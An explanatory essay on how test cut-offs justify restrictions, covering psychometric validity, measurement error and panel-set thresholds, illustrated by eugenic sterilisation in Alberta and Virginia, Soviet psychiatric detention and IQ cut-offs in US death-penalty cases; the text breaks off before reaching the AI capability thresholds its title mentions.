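# When a test score triggers a restriction: the validity of cut-offs, from IQ tests to dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

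## How a test score becomes grounds for restriction

Schools, courts, employers and regulators often sort people or things by a test score or an expert's rating, and treat those above a line differently from those below it. The line is called a *cut score*, or cut-off. Many cut-offs decide only who gets a certificate, but some come with a *trigger*, a rule that places a restriction on those on one side. Since the early twentieth century, governments have used triggers in decisions about whom to sterilise, execute or hold in custody. Employers have used them to screen staff, and AI developers now use them to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

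The tools for judging such a line come mostly from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, with some elementary probability added.

### The chain from construct to action

In a hypothetical case, a transport authority worries that some bus drivers notice hazards too late. It shows each driver 100 short clips of traffic and asks them to tap a screen when they see danger. The score is the number of clips in which the driver tapped in time. The authority classifies any driver who scores below 40 as "unfit" and suspends their licence.

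The ability to notice hazards is the *construct*, the property that the authority wants to measure. The clips are the test. The remaining elements are the score, the cut score of 40, the category and the action. Any one of these can be wrong even when the others are right.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two ways a test can miss the construct it is meant to measure. It can be too narrow, as a video-based driving test would be if every clip showed a dry road at noon. It can also pick up something extraneous, so that drivers lose points because they have never used a touch screen or gain some because they have seen the clips before. Messick thinks every assessment has both faults.

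At later steps, the score may be a fluke, or 40 may be the wrong cut-off. The category "unfit" may imply more than the score supports, since it sounds permanent and the driver may have had a fever. Suspension may do no good if the driver needs a week of training. A National Academies report on school testing sets three standards that correspond to these problems: appropriate measurement, appropriate attribution of cause and appropriate treatment. The authority could measure the driver appropriately and still fail the other two standards.

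### Validity as a claim about use

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, most theorists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed property of a test, which they could express as a statistic. Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, did much to displace that view. For him, validity is a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations *and actions* that people base on a score. Validity therefore belongs to claims based on the hazard test rather than to the test itself, and we have to judge the claim "drivers below 40 notice hazards too late" separately from the claim "we should suspend drivers below 40". Messick's framework doesn't depend on the subject being human, because he uses "score" very broadly, for ratings and clinical appraisals as well as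 numbers, and for attributes of objects and institutions as well as people.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this into a procedure. His argument-based approach, which Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, sets out at length, asks the tester to write down each inference between the performance and the decision and then to look for evidence on each. A guide to the approach, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, works with four inferences. For the bus drivers they would be:

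- scoring: the software recorded the taps correctly;
- generalisation: a driver would do about as well on 100 other clips;
- extrapolation: drivers who miss hazards on film also miss them on the road;
- implications: suspending drivers who score below 40 does more good than harm.

The guide advises spending effort on the most questionable assumptions, and treats the final decision as the most important inference. This advice is hard to follow, and evidence tends to accumulate for the least doubtful assumptions because they are easier to check. The authority can check scoring and generalisation fairly quickly by testing people twice. Checking extrapolation requires crash records, and checking the final decision requires some estimate of what would have happened to the suspended drivers and their passengers without the suspension.

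Much of this is in the professional rules for testing in the United States, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three bodies publish them jointly, AERA (for educational researchers), APA (for psychologists) and NCME (for specialists in educational measurement), most recently in 2014. The opening chapter, *Validity*, states that it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test" without naming an interpretation and a use. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not justify using the same scores to promote pupils or to grade their teachers. Anyone who puts a test to a new use is responsible for justifying that use, and strong evidence for one step doesn't excuse weak evidence for another. These rules are not law, but a 2010 report to Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, notes that American courts have consistently deferred to them.

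Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the wide definition of validity makes one word cover "two incompatible concerns", the support for what a score means and the support for what someone does with it. This has some force, because a thermometer can be accurate even if the rule "send home anyone above 37 degrees" is foolish, and it seems odd to count that against the thermometer. Messick partly answers the objection by distinguishing harm that results from a bad measurement, which is the tester's problem, from harm that results from a good one, which is a problem of social policy. The dispute is largely about vocabulary and makes little difference to restrictions, because on either view the authority must justify both what it takes the score to mean and the suspension.

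### Error near the line

A driver who took the hazard test every week would not get the same score every week. *Reliability* is the name for the consistency of scores over such repetitions. In a narrower sense, which *Reliability*, the second chapter of the 2014 Standards, also records, it is the correlation between scores on two equivalent forms of a test, with 1 as perfect agreement. From it comes the *standard error of measurement* (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and the *true score*, meaning the average that the same person would reach over many testings:

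SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread across everyone tested. Suppose bus drivers average 60 on the hazard test with an SD of 10, and the test has a respectable reliability of 0.91. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is then 10 × √(1 − 0.91), or 3 points.

A standard error of three points on a 100-point test makes no practical difference to a driver whose true score is 60, well above the cut-off of 40. But a driver whose true score is 41 has a 37% chance of scoring below 40 on any one sitting and losing the licence, assuming errors follow a bell curve. A driver whose true score is 39 has the same chance of passing and keeping it.

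The SEM describes how observed scores scatter around a true score, but people often use it as if it described how true scores scatter around an observed one. Harvill, in the teaching module *Standard Error of Measurement*, which NCME posted in 2025, asks whether someone who scores 40 on a test with an SEM of 3 has a two-in-three chance of having a true score between 37 and 43. Strictly, that doesn't follow. Estimating a true score from an observed one also requires taking into account how common each true score is. True scores near 40 are rare among drivers who average 60, so a score of 40 comes more often from a somewhat better driver on a bad day than from a worse driver on a good one. The standard correction moves the estimate towards the average in proportion to the test's unreliability: 60 + 0.91 × (40 − 60) = 41.8. The two-in-three band then runs from about 39 to 45.

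The consequence is a bit startling. A driver who scores 39, and whom the authority therefore suspends, is more likely than not to have a true score of 40 or above. The break-even point on these figures is an observed score of 38. (A lawyer for the authority could reply that this driver belongs to some group with a lower average, such as drivers with recent accidents, and the estimate would then move. Which group to use is a real source of argument.)

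The SEM for a whole test is also an average, and *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores* points out that the error near the cut-off will probably differ from it. The 1999 edition of the Standards, quoted in NCME's *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), therefore told testers to report the standard error near each cut score and to estimate what percentage of people would end up in the same category on a second testing. When few people fail, that percentage can be high even if the test measures nothing. A machine that picked 2% of drivers at random to fail, then did the same a week later, would put about 96% of drivers in the same category both times.

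None of this detects a constant error. A driver who fumbles with touch screens will fumble again next week and get another low score.

### How panels choose the cut-off

Gene Glass, an American education researcher, heard measurement specialists describe how they set their own pass marks and could hardly believe how casual they were. In an essay that his online archive posted in 2022, Glass reports that one always required two-thirds of the items to be correct because he was a sort of "liberal guy", another required 70%, and a third took pride in requiring 90%. None of them had considered whether the questions would be easy or hard.

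Many testing organisations now set cut scores using panels of judges and a written procedure. The best-known is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971 and credited to Ledyard Tucker. Zieky and Perie describe the steps in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. The organisers recruit judges who know the subject and the people taking the test. The judges agree on a description of the *borderline* case, somebody who only just deserves to pass. For each item, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline person would get it right or, if probabilities feel unnatural, how many out of 100 such people would. The judges may revise their estimates after hearing one another's reasons. Adding up a judge's estimates gives that judge's cut score, and averaging across judges gives the panel's.

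Here are three judges and five of the traffic clips.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Clip 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Clip 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Clip 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Clip 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The judges' sums average 2.00 out of 5, which gives a cut-off of 40 on a test of 100 similar clips. Judge B alone would have set it at 30 and Judge C at 50. Ricker takes the standard deviation of the judges' sums as the uncertainty of the cut score, which is 10 points on the longer test. The more usual formula for the error of an average divides this by the square root of the number of judges and gives about 6. Both figures are well above the 3-point SEM. This uncertainty matters to the drivers because, if scores average 60 with an SD of 10, a cut-off of 30 suspends about one driver in 740, a cut-off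 of 40 about one in 44, and a cut-off of 50 about one in six.

Real panels are larger (Zieky and Perie mention 10 to 15 judges), and discussion can narrow the spread but not remove it. Zieky and Perie say that no "true" cut score exists for even a perfect panel to find, and that equally able and well-meaning groups will set different ones because cut scores express opinions. Judges who see the correct answers beforehand may think the questions are easier than they are and set a higher cut score. Judges also have to imagine the borderline driver, so Zieky and Perie want a "reality check" against the scores of actual people.

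NCME's *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) gives two accounts from the literature of what makes a panel's cut score a good one. Cizek drops the idea of a true dividing point and requires a process that is rational, consistent and explicit. Kane separates the *passing score*, a point on the scale, from the *performance standard*, the minimally adequate level of performance that the point represents. Kane's distinction seems more useful when a score can lead to restriction, because a panel can follow every step and still never say what an adequate driver does on the road, and then nobody can check whether a score of 40 corresponds to it. The 1999 Standards required clear documentation of the rationale and procedure behind a cut score. Zieky and Perie suggest keeping records as though someone will have to reconstruct and defend the whole study long after the participants have forgotten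 it.

### Four outcomes and a base rate

Once the line is in place, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | True positive | False positive |
| Left alone | False negative | True negative |

The "property" is whatever justifies the restriction. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the cut-off catches, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Both are calculated down the columns of the table. A person who has just lost a licence cares about the top row, which gives the share of restricted people who have the property. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of those tested who have the property.

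Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose the transport authority also screens for a sleep disorder that makes driving dangerous, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It tries the test on 1,000 drivers from each of three groups.

| Group tested | Base rate | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Predictive value |
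|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred by a doctor | 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Complained of tiredness | 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| All drivers | 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | about 8% |

The test is the same in all three rows, and an official could truthfully describe it as "90% accurate" in each. But among all drivers, eleven healthy people fail it for every ill person who does, because healthy drivers far outnumber ill ones.

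In the bottom row, a stricter cut-off might raise specificity to 99% but lower sensitivity to 50%. About a third of those who fail would then be ill, but half the ill drivers would stay on the road. Alternatively, the authority could retest the 108 who failed, which would raise the predictive value to 45% if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. They often won't be, because whatever caused the first error (a medicine, say, or an odd sleeping pattern) is still present. The calculation also assumes the same sensitivity in every group. Doctors probably refer the more obvious cases, which are easier to catch, so sensitivity is probably lower among drivers who weren't referred.

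### The price of each error

Is an 8% chance of illness enough to suspend someone? No statistic can settle that, but a short derivation shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the probability that a driver has the disorder, given everything the authority knows. Count the cost of a correct decision as zero. If the authority suspends, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Suspending is the cheaper course when the first product is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives:

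Restrict when p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If suspending a healthy driver is as bad as leaving an ill one on the road, the threshold for suspension is a 50% probability that the driver is ill. If leaving the ill driver on the road is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. The maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers implies a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91%.

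The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what ratio a cut-off implies. An authority that suspends everyone who fails the sleep test, in the group where the base rate is 1%, is acting as though a missed case were at least eleven times as bad as a wrongful suspension, whether or not it has considered that ratio. The ratio may be justified when a driver carries forty passengers. It would have to be higher still to justify suspending people who only just failed, because they are less likely to be ill than the 8% average for everyone who failed.

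Zieky and Perie also conclude, without using algebra, that moving a cut score to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Nearly everyone agrees which error is worse when the test is for airline pilots, but people disagree when it is for school pupils. Zieky and Perie call the choice a matter of values, not of empirical truth. They add that a cut score would be unnecessary if one of the errors did no harm.

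One fair objection is that the rule adds up harms as though they fell on one person, when a false positive harms the suspended driver and a false negative harms the passengers. Someone who thinks of a licence or of liberty as a right may refuse to trade it at any ratio. This is a real limit of the rule, and the usual response is to demand a much higher probability before imposing the gravest restrictions. A correct suspension also does harm, since the driver loses a wage, but that only changes the rule's inputs.

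The harm of a wrongful suspension also depends on how long it lasts. If the suspension is permanent and as harmful as a missed case, the threshold is 50%. If a retest within a week can lift it, and that cuts the harm to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 9%. A weak test can therefore justify a brief, reversible restriction even when it can't justify a lasting one.

Institutions tend to notice when they have been too lenient more than when they have been too strict. If a licensing authority leaves an ill driver on the road, there may be a crash and an inquiry. If it suspends a healthy driver, no later event shows that the driver would have been safe. Unless someone keeps checking for false positives, they go unnoticed, and institutions move the cut-off towards more restriction in response to the errors they do see.

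### Questions for any cut-off that restricts

1. What did the test measure, and how far was that from the property that was supposed to justify the restriction?
2. How large was the error at the line itself, counting both the noise in the scores and the disagreement over where the line should go?
3. How rare was the property among those tested, and so how many of the restricted cases really had it?
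4. Who bore the false positives and who bore the false negatives, and did the people who set the line bear either?
5. Could the restricted party contest the result, and could anyone reverse the restriction before the harm was done?

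## Intelligence tests and compulsory sterilisation

Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a physician, devised their intelligence scale in the 1900s to find children who were doing badly at school and would benefit from special teaching. Binet had a course ready for them, called "mental orthopaedics", with exercises meant to turn the child from a listener into an active pupil (Wahlsten, *The Consequences of Eugenic Sterilization in Alberta*). A child picked out by mistake sat through some unnecessary lessons, so a rough test was good enough.

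Henry Goddard, who ran a research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for the "feeble-minded", translated the scale into English and used it to grade adults. The scale gives a *mental age*, the age at which an average child does as well as the person tested. Goddard classed adults with a mental age of up to 2 as "idiots", 3 to 7 as "imbeciles", and 8 to 12 as "morons", a word he coined from Greek. (In some accounts the last band starts at 10, but it still ends at 12.) He believed that feeble-mindedness was hereditary, and that morons were the greatest danger because they could pass for normal and have children. On that view, the state should keep them in institutions or sterilise them.

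Sterilisation laws came out of eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. Indiana passed the first in 1907, before Goddard had defined his classes, and Caulfield and Robertson, in *Eugenic Policies in Alberta*, count fifteen American states with such laws by 1917 and thirty-one by 1937. Intelligence tests gave officials a way to decide whom the laws covered. But evidence that a scale finds pupils who need help does not show that adults with the same scores will have defective children, and nobody had evidence that they would.

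### The Army results

In 1917 the psychologist Robert Yerkes began testing American recruits. Community Living's *The great American IQ panic of 1917* puts the number tested at 1.75 million. Men who could read took a written test, and the rest took a pictorial one. The uses Yerkes listed for the results included removing mentally defective men, balancing ability between units and finding candidates for officer training.

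The programme also, in effect, tested Goddard's cut-off on ordinary men, and the cut-off failed. The average white recruit had a mental age of 13, just above the moron class. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* reports that around half of recruits tested at or below the moron level, while Community Living reports that 37% of white and 89% of Black Americans were in that class. The two counts cover different groups. They may also differ on whether a man with a mental age between 12 and 13 counts as 12, which would affect the figures a good deal because the average was so close to the cut-off.

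On either count the result was absurd. The label implied that a man could not manage ordinary life unaided, yet most of these men had presumably managed it until the Army called them up. Psychologists later defined mental deficiency as the lowest 2% or 2.5% of the population. Suppose 2% of recruits could not cope and the test identified all of them. If it put half of all recruits at or below the moron level, at most one in 25 of the men it flagged had the incapacity the label implied.

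The tests were partly at fault. Understanding Race's *Yerkes Intelligence Test* notes that men took them under very different conditions, and that scores tended to reflect how long they had lived in the United States and how familiar they were with its dominant culture. This is Messick's second kind of fault, in which a test measures something irrelevant.

Many people took the average of 13 as a sign that the country was in decline, though Yerkes and his colleagues could have concluded that the cut-off was too high. New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests* quotes Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who wrote on the history of intelligence testing, on how the figure became a rallying point for eugenicists. Yerkes himself warned of "the menace of race deterioration" in his June 1922 foreword to Carl Brigham's *A Study of American Intelligence*, which analysed the Army data.

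The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked this reading in *The New Republic* later that year. He pointed out that the average adult cannot have less than average adult intelligence, and compared the claim to saying that the average mile is three-quarters of a mile long. If a vast sample of soldiers fell short of the adult standard, he argued, the standard was wrong. It rested on a far smaller sample of Californians. Lippmann also denied that anyone had shown that the tests measured a fixed, inherited capacity. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had adapted Binet's scale and set the standard, replied in the same magazine but had no good answer on the arithmetic. He mostly ridiculed Lippmann, and likened him to opponents of evolution.

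Goddard eventually came close to Lippmann's view. In 1928 he conceded that it was absurd to call everybody with a mental age of 12 or less feeble-minded, that most people who tested at 12 were not defective, and that morons did not generally need to live in institutions. That year the Canadian province of Alberta passed a sterilisation law. Wahlsten (1997) reports in *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King* that Emily Murphy, a magistrate who had campaigned for the law, was still citing Goddard as an authority in 1932.

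### Leilani Muir and the Alberta Eugenics Board

Alberta's Sexual Sterilization Act set up a four-person board. Its members could order the sterilisation of a patient leaving a mental hospital if they all agreed that the patient might otherwise pass on a disability to children. The patient had to consent, or a relative if the patient could not. In 1937 the government dropped the consent requirement for "mentally defective" patients and added a second ground for surgery, the risk of mental injury to the patient or any children. R. Kenneth Thomson, who later chaired the board, said its cut-off for mental deficiency was an IQ of 70. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2% of people score below 70.

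Leilani Muir came from a poor family, and her mother tried to starve her and wanted her out of the house. In July 1955, days before her eleventh birthday, she entered the Provincial Training School for Mental Defectives in Red Deer. No psychologist had tested her. In the space on the admission form for facts indicating mental deficiency, the superintendent, L. J. le Vann, wrote, "Pleasant looking child. Talks easily and volubly". A month later a provincial clinic told him that its psychiatrist had suspected an emotional problem rather than a mental deficiency. By then her mother had signed a consent to sterilisation, which the school required for admission.

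In November 1957 Muir, now 13, went to Calgary for an IQ test, on which she scored 70 on the verbal part, 64 on the performance part and 64 overall. A week later she appeared briefly before the board, which ordered her sterilisation. The summary it was given described her as a good reader who was "doing very well in school". It also included complaints about her temper and noted her interest in boys. John MacEachran, who had founded the University of Alberta's philosophy and psychology departments and chaired the board for 36 years, signed the approval, as City Museum Edmonton's *Leilani Muir and Eugenics in Alberta* (2023) records. In January 1959 a surgeon destroyed her fallopian tubes. The staff had told her only that she was having her appendix out, and the surgeon removed that too, although it was healthy.

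Muir left the school in 1965, married, and spent years finding out why she could not conceive. In 1989 she sought help for depression and scored 89 on another IQ test, which was part of the assessment.

A good IQ test has a standard error of measurement of about 3 points, so chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 25 points between two scores. Something else must have lowered the first score or, less plausibly, raised the second. Wahlsten points to poor schooling, the journey, the strange city, and examiners who knew that she came from the training school and was due before the board. Two tests taken three decades apart cannot establish what her ability was at 13, but the board's own file was more consistent with the second score.

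Muir sued, and in 1996 Justice Joanne Veit found that her intelligence had been normal and that the province had improperly detained her for a decade. The province had already admitted that the sterilisation was wrongful and left the amount of damages to the court. Veit called the harm "catastrophic" and awarded Muir 740,780 Canadian dollars, and later another 230,000 for legal costs. By 1999 more than 950 other claims had followed, according to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication. That number is equal to about a third of the people sterilised under the Act.

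The best figures on the board come from a database that Grekul, Krahn and Odynak built for the claimants' lawyers and later used in *Sterilizing the “Feeble-minded”* (2004). Between 1929 and 1972 the board considered 4,785 cases. It approved 4,739 (99%), deferred the rest and refused none. Surgeons sterilised 2,834 people. The board spent an average of at most about 13 minutes on each case.

A high approval rate could mean that the institutions presented only clear cases, but the board also approved Muir's case, which was not clear. A panel that never rejects a case has a specificity of zero, and its approval adds no information to the judgement of whoever sent the case.

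Consent was the only check that worked. Of the patients the board approved for sterilisation, 89% were eventually sterilised when it attached no consent condition, compared with 15% when it required only the patient's own consent. At the training school, the board asked for patient consent in only 1% of the cases it approved, because nearly all the school's patients had a diagnosis of mental deficiency. So in practice, a score below 70 both supported the case for surgery and helped to take away the patient's right to refuse it.

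Aboriginal people lost that right disproportionately often. They made up 2% to 3% of the province's population but 6% of the cases. Among them, 77% were diagnosed as mentally deficient, compared with 55% of all patients, and 74% were sterilised, compared with 60%. Biased test scores may have contributed. Wahlsten cites an Alberta survey in which children from one-room rural schools averaged ten IQ points less than children in large towns, as did children from homes where the family spoke a language other than English, mostly French or Ukrainian. If a group averages 90 instead of 100, about 9% of its members score below 70 instead of about 2%. But Grekul and colleagues found that Eastern European patients were diagnosed as deficient less often than average, so the tests can't be the whole explanation.

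### Three generations in Virginia

Alberta's board met in private and without court oversight, but this may not fully explain the outcome. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck even after giving her a hearing, a lawyer and an appeal to the United States Supreme Court.

Buck was 18 and living at the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded when Virginia passed its sterilisation law in 1924. She was the first person officials selected for sterilisation under it, according to Gould's essay *Carrie Buck's Daughter*. Supporters of the law arranged the court challenge to it themselves to win a court's approval, according to a review of the historian Paul Lombardo's book on the case by Textbook History, a history blog.

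The state argued that feeble-mindedness ran through three generations of the family. Testers had given Carrie a mental age of nine and her mother Emma one of just under eight. The state's expert also counted it against Carrie that she had borne a child outside marriage. That child, Vivian, was the third generation, and she was only a few months old. An archived article, *Buck v. Bell*, names her examiner as Arthur Estabrook, a field worker for a eugenics organisation, who reported after a cursory look that she "showed backwardness". Gould attributes the diagnosis to a social worker. Either way, nobody could have predicted much about Vivian's adult intelligence at that age, and an examiner who already believed her mother and grandmother were defective could hardly provide independent evidence.

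The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the fallopian tubes, and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Carrie's mental age of nine made her a moron, not an imbecile, under Goddard's classification, but Holmes did not examine whether the label was right.

Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, argued that Buck was not feeble-minded. A relative of her foster parents had raped her, by her own account, and the family had sent her away to hide the pregnancy. Her lawyer, a friend of the men who had promoted the law, called no witnesses for her. The records that Lombardo found over the years include Carrie's medical file and the grade book showing Vivian on her school's honour roll (Georgia State University, 2014). Vivian made the honour roll in April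 1931 and died the following year. A lawyer who really opposed the state's case could have used this evidence to contest the facts in court, except for Vivian's school record, which came too late to help her mother.

### Would a better test have justified the operations?

A perfectly accurate IQ test would probably have spared Muir, if the board had kept to its own cut-off. But the category "mentally defective" would still have been flawed, because it suggested a single condition with a single kind of cause. A low score can come from a genetic disorder, an illness, neglect or a bad school, and the score does not show which. Leading textbooks of the 1950s warned against diagnosing mental deficiency from an intelligence test alone. The province already had another explanation on file, because Muir's mother had told clinic staff in 1951 that she drank heavily during the pregnancy.

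The law's original purpose was to stop people from passing on a disability, so the board needed to know how likely each patient's children were to inherit one. Even a correct diagnosis of low intelligence would not have established that. Wahlsten, who specialises in the genetics of behaviour, used methods available at the time to work out what the policy could have achieved. He is not neutral, since he edited Muir's memoir and served as an expert witness in the later claims, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

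He begins with a *recessive* disorder, which appears only in a child who receives a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. Suppose it affects one person in 2,500, which is more common than any such cause of mental deficiency known in the 1950s. About 4% of the population then carry one faulty copy and are healthy. If 100,000 people pair off at random and have four children per couple, and affected people have as many children as everyone else, sterilising every affected person prevents 160 births. Four of those children would have had the disorder. Its frequency falls only from one in 2,500 to one in 2,595, because nearly all affected children have two healthy parents, whom the policy would not sterilise.

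Judged by what the law was meant to prevent, then, a flawless test in this example has a predictive value of one in 40.

Intelligence as a whole depends on many genes and on the environment, and here Wahlsten uses the animal breeder's formula:

Change in the next generation's average = h² × S

S is the difference between the average score of those allowed to have children and the average of the whole population. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from genetic differences. If Alberta had sterilised every child with an IQ below 70, about ten times as many as it did, S would have been 0.758 points. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's average IQ would have risen by 0.38 points. The true heritability is disputed, but even at its maximum of 1 the gain would have been below one point. The estimated gain from Alberta's actual programme is 0.04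 points.

The strongest hereditary case for sterilisation is a *dominant* disorder, which passes to half of an affected person's children on average. If the disorder appears in childhood, sterilisation could almost eliminate it in a generation. But doctors recognised these disorders mostly by physical signs, so an IQ cut-off was the wrong way to identify them. Alberta's law also had its safeguards backwards. From 1942 it covered Huntington's chorea, a dominant disorder, but required consent unless the patient was also psychotic. It required no consent for "mental defectives", although the evidence of inheritance was far weaker for them.

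The ground for sterilisation added in 1937 is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on genes. Someone might argue that a person who cannot look after a child should not have one, whatever the cause. A more accurate test would help that argument a little, but IQ is still only a proxy for the ability to raise a child. A government that doubts a particular parent can offer help, supervise or, as a last resort, remove the child, all after seeing how the parent copes. The board predicted how a 13-year-old girl would cope as a parent and had her sterilised, which nobody could reverse when a later test contradicted the prediction.

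The dates cast doubt on a former board member's claim, reported in *Democracy was never intended for degenerates* (Cairney, 1996), that the board's decisions were based on the best scientific advice of the time. The University of Alberta was teaching Mendelian genetics before the Act passed, and a British expert, Reginald Langdon-Down, had explained in the 1920s that most cases of mental defect arose in the children of apparently normal parents. The board had no geneticist until Margaret Thompson joined in 1960. She later defended the sterilisation of boys with Down syndrome, who were almost certainly infertile already, on the ground that nothing would be lost by making "assurance doubly sure". If a mistaken operation does no harm, then under the rule for weighing errors the board should operate at any probability above zero, and a better test would hardly have changed its decisions.

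Soviet psychiatrists detained political dissidents under a diagnosis that involved no test score. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who led the dominant Moscow school of psychiatry, taught that schizophrenia could take a "sluggish" form, which developed slowly and might produce no hallucinations. Its supposed signs included stubbornness, conflict with authority and "reformist delusions", so a psychiatrist could count a wish to change the political system as a symptom. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya, who had joined a protest on Red Square in 1968 against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, received this diagnosis and remained in detention until 1972. Muir could eventually challenge her score of 64 with a later score of 89, but Gorbanevskaya could dispute only the opinion of experts, who could treat her disagreement as further evidence of illness. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the Soviet abuses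 in 1977, and the Soviet society of psychiatrists, facing expulsion, left the association in 1983.

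## The IQ score of 70 and the death penalty

U.S. states may not execute a person with an intellectual disability, so an IQ score below 70 can help save a defendant's life in a murder case, whereas in Alberta it helped take away a patient's right to refuse surgery. A score above 70 exposes the defendant to the death penalty. In *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court was supposed to settle how courts should treat a man with five scores, all slightly above 70, but it dismissed the case without deciding the question.

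If a test overstates a defendant's IQ, the state may execute someone whom the Constitution protects, and nobody can undo that. If it understates his IQ, a murderer whom the state could lawfully have executed stays in prison. Alabama makes the defendant prove that he is more likely than not intellectually disabled. Under the rule for weighing errors, this 50% threshold implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, which is hard to reconcile with the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), which filed a brief supporting Alabama, partly answers this objection by noting that the question arises only after a jury has convicted the defendant, heard the evidence about his intelligence and still favoured death. That is a real safeguard, although the man whose appeal produced the ban had argued that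 juries couldn't sort these cases reliably.

### From Atkins to Moore

That man was Daryl Atkins, who had abducted, robbed and shot an American airman, Eric Nesbitt. At his trial in Virginia, one psychologist put his IQ at 59 and another said his intelligence was at least average. The jury sentenced him to death. Under *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), a state could execute a defendant with an intellectual disability as long as the jury had been free to weigh the disability in his favour.

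In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. The Court relied partly on a shift among the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). Two states with the death penalty barred the practice in 1989, and sixteen more had done so by 2002. The Court also reasoned that people with impaired intellect are less to blame for what they do, and that the threat of execution deters them less. Disability was therefore a proxy for blameworthiness, the property that mattered, and IQ soon became a proxy for part of disability.

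The Court left the details to the states. Alabama's courts adopted a definition that required an IQ of 70 or below, significant deficits in *adaptive behaviour* (the skills of daily life, such as communicating, looking after oneself and getting on with people), and the appearance of both before age 18.

Florida's courts refused to consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a defendant had scored 70 or below. They rejected the claim of a man with seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court objected that Florida treated a score as conclusive where experts would consider other evidence, and that it ignored the test's standard error of measurement. It ruled that a defendant whose score has an error range that reaches 70 must be allowed to present evidence about his daily functioning. But the Court did not forbid every cut-off, and it left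 open whether a state could stop the inquiry at 75.

*Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned how courts use the error range. Moore had a score of 74, with an error range of 69 to 79. The Texas court reasoned that he had probably been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly, so his true score must lie in the upper part of the range. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, holding that facts about one test-taker can't narrow the test's error range. It also criticised the Texas court for judging his daily functioning by factors its own judges had devised and for giving too much weight to what he did well. After a second appeal, the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that Moore was intellectually disabled.

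The choice of scores also mattered in that case. Six of Moore's IQ scores averaged 70.66, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Texas court had accepted only two, the 74 and a 78.

### Joseph Smith's five tests

In 1997, two days after Joseph Smith was released from custody, he and an accomplice lured Durk Van Dam to an isolated place to rob him. They beat him to death and attacked him with a power saw. An Alabama jury convicted Smith and voted 11 to 1 for death, and the judge agreed. Smith took five IQ tests over 38 years. The standard errors are the ones the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation used in its calculations.

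| Year | Test | Setting | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Wechsler, children's, revised | School | 75 | 3.19 |
| 1982 | Wechsler, children's, revised | School | 74 | 3.19 |
| 1998 | Wechsler, adult, revised | Murder trial | 72 | 2.53 |
| 2014 | Stanford-Binet, fifth edition | Smith's expert | 78 | 2.30 |
| 2017 | Wechsler, adult, fourth edition | Alabama's expert | 74 | 2.16 |

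One advantage of the 1998 score over the later ones is that Smith had less reason to do badly on purpose. He took that test before *Atkins*, when evidence of disability could hurt a defendant by making him look dangerous. The examiner, James Chudy, reported that Smith seemed to try his best. Chudy placed him in the borderline range, but closer to people with a disability than to the low average range.

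At a federal hearing in 2017, experts interpreted the same scores differently. Glen King, an expert for Alabama, thought Smith's real ability was low average. Smith had scored 86 on perceptual reasoning but lower on the verbal part, which King took as a sign of a learning disability. King also relied on how Smith had talked with him. John Fabian, an expert for Smith, had administered the test on which Smith scored 78, the highest of the five. He thought the scores were consistent with an intellectual disability, given Smith's poor academic achievement and his trouble with planning and self-control. A second defence expert agreed, particularly because of the standard error.

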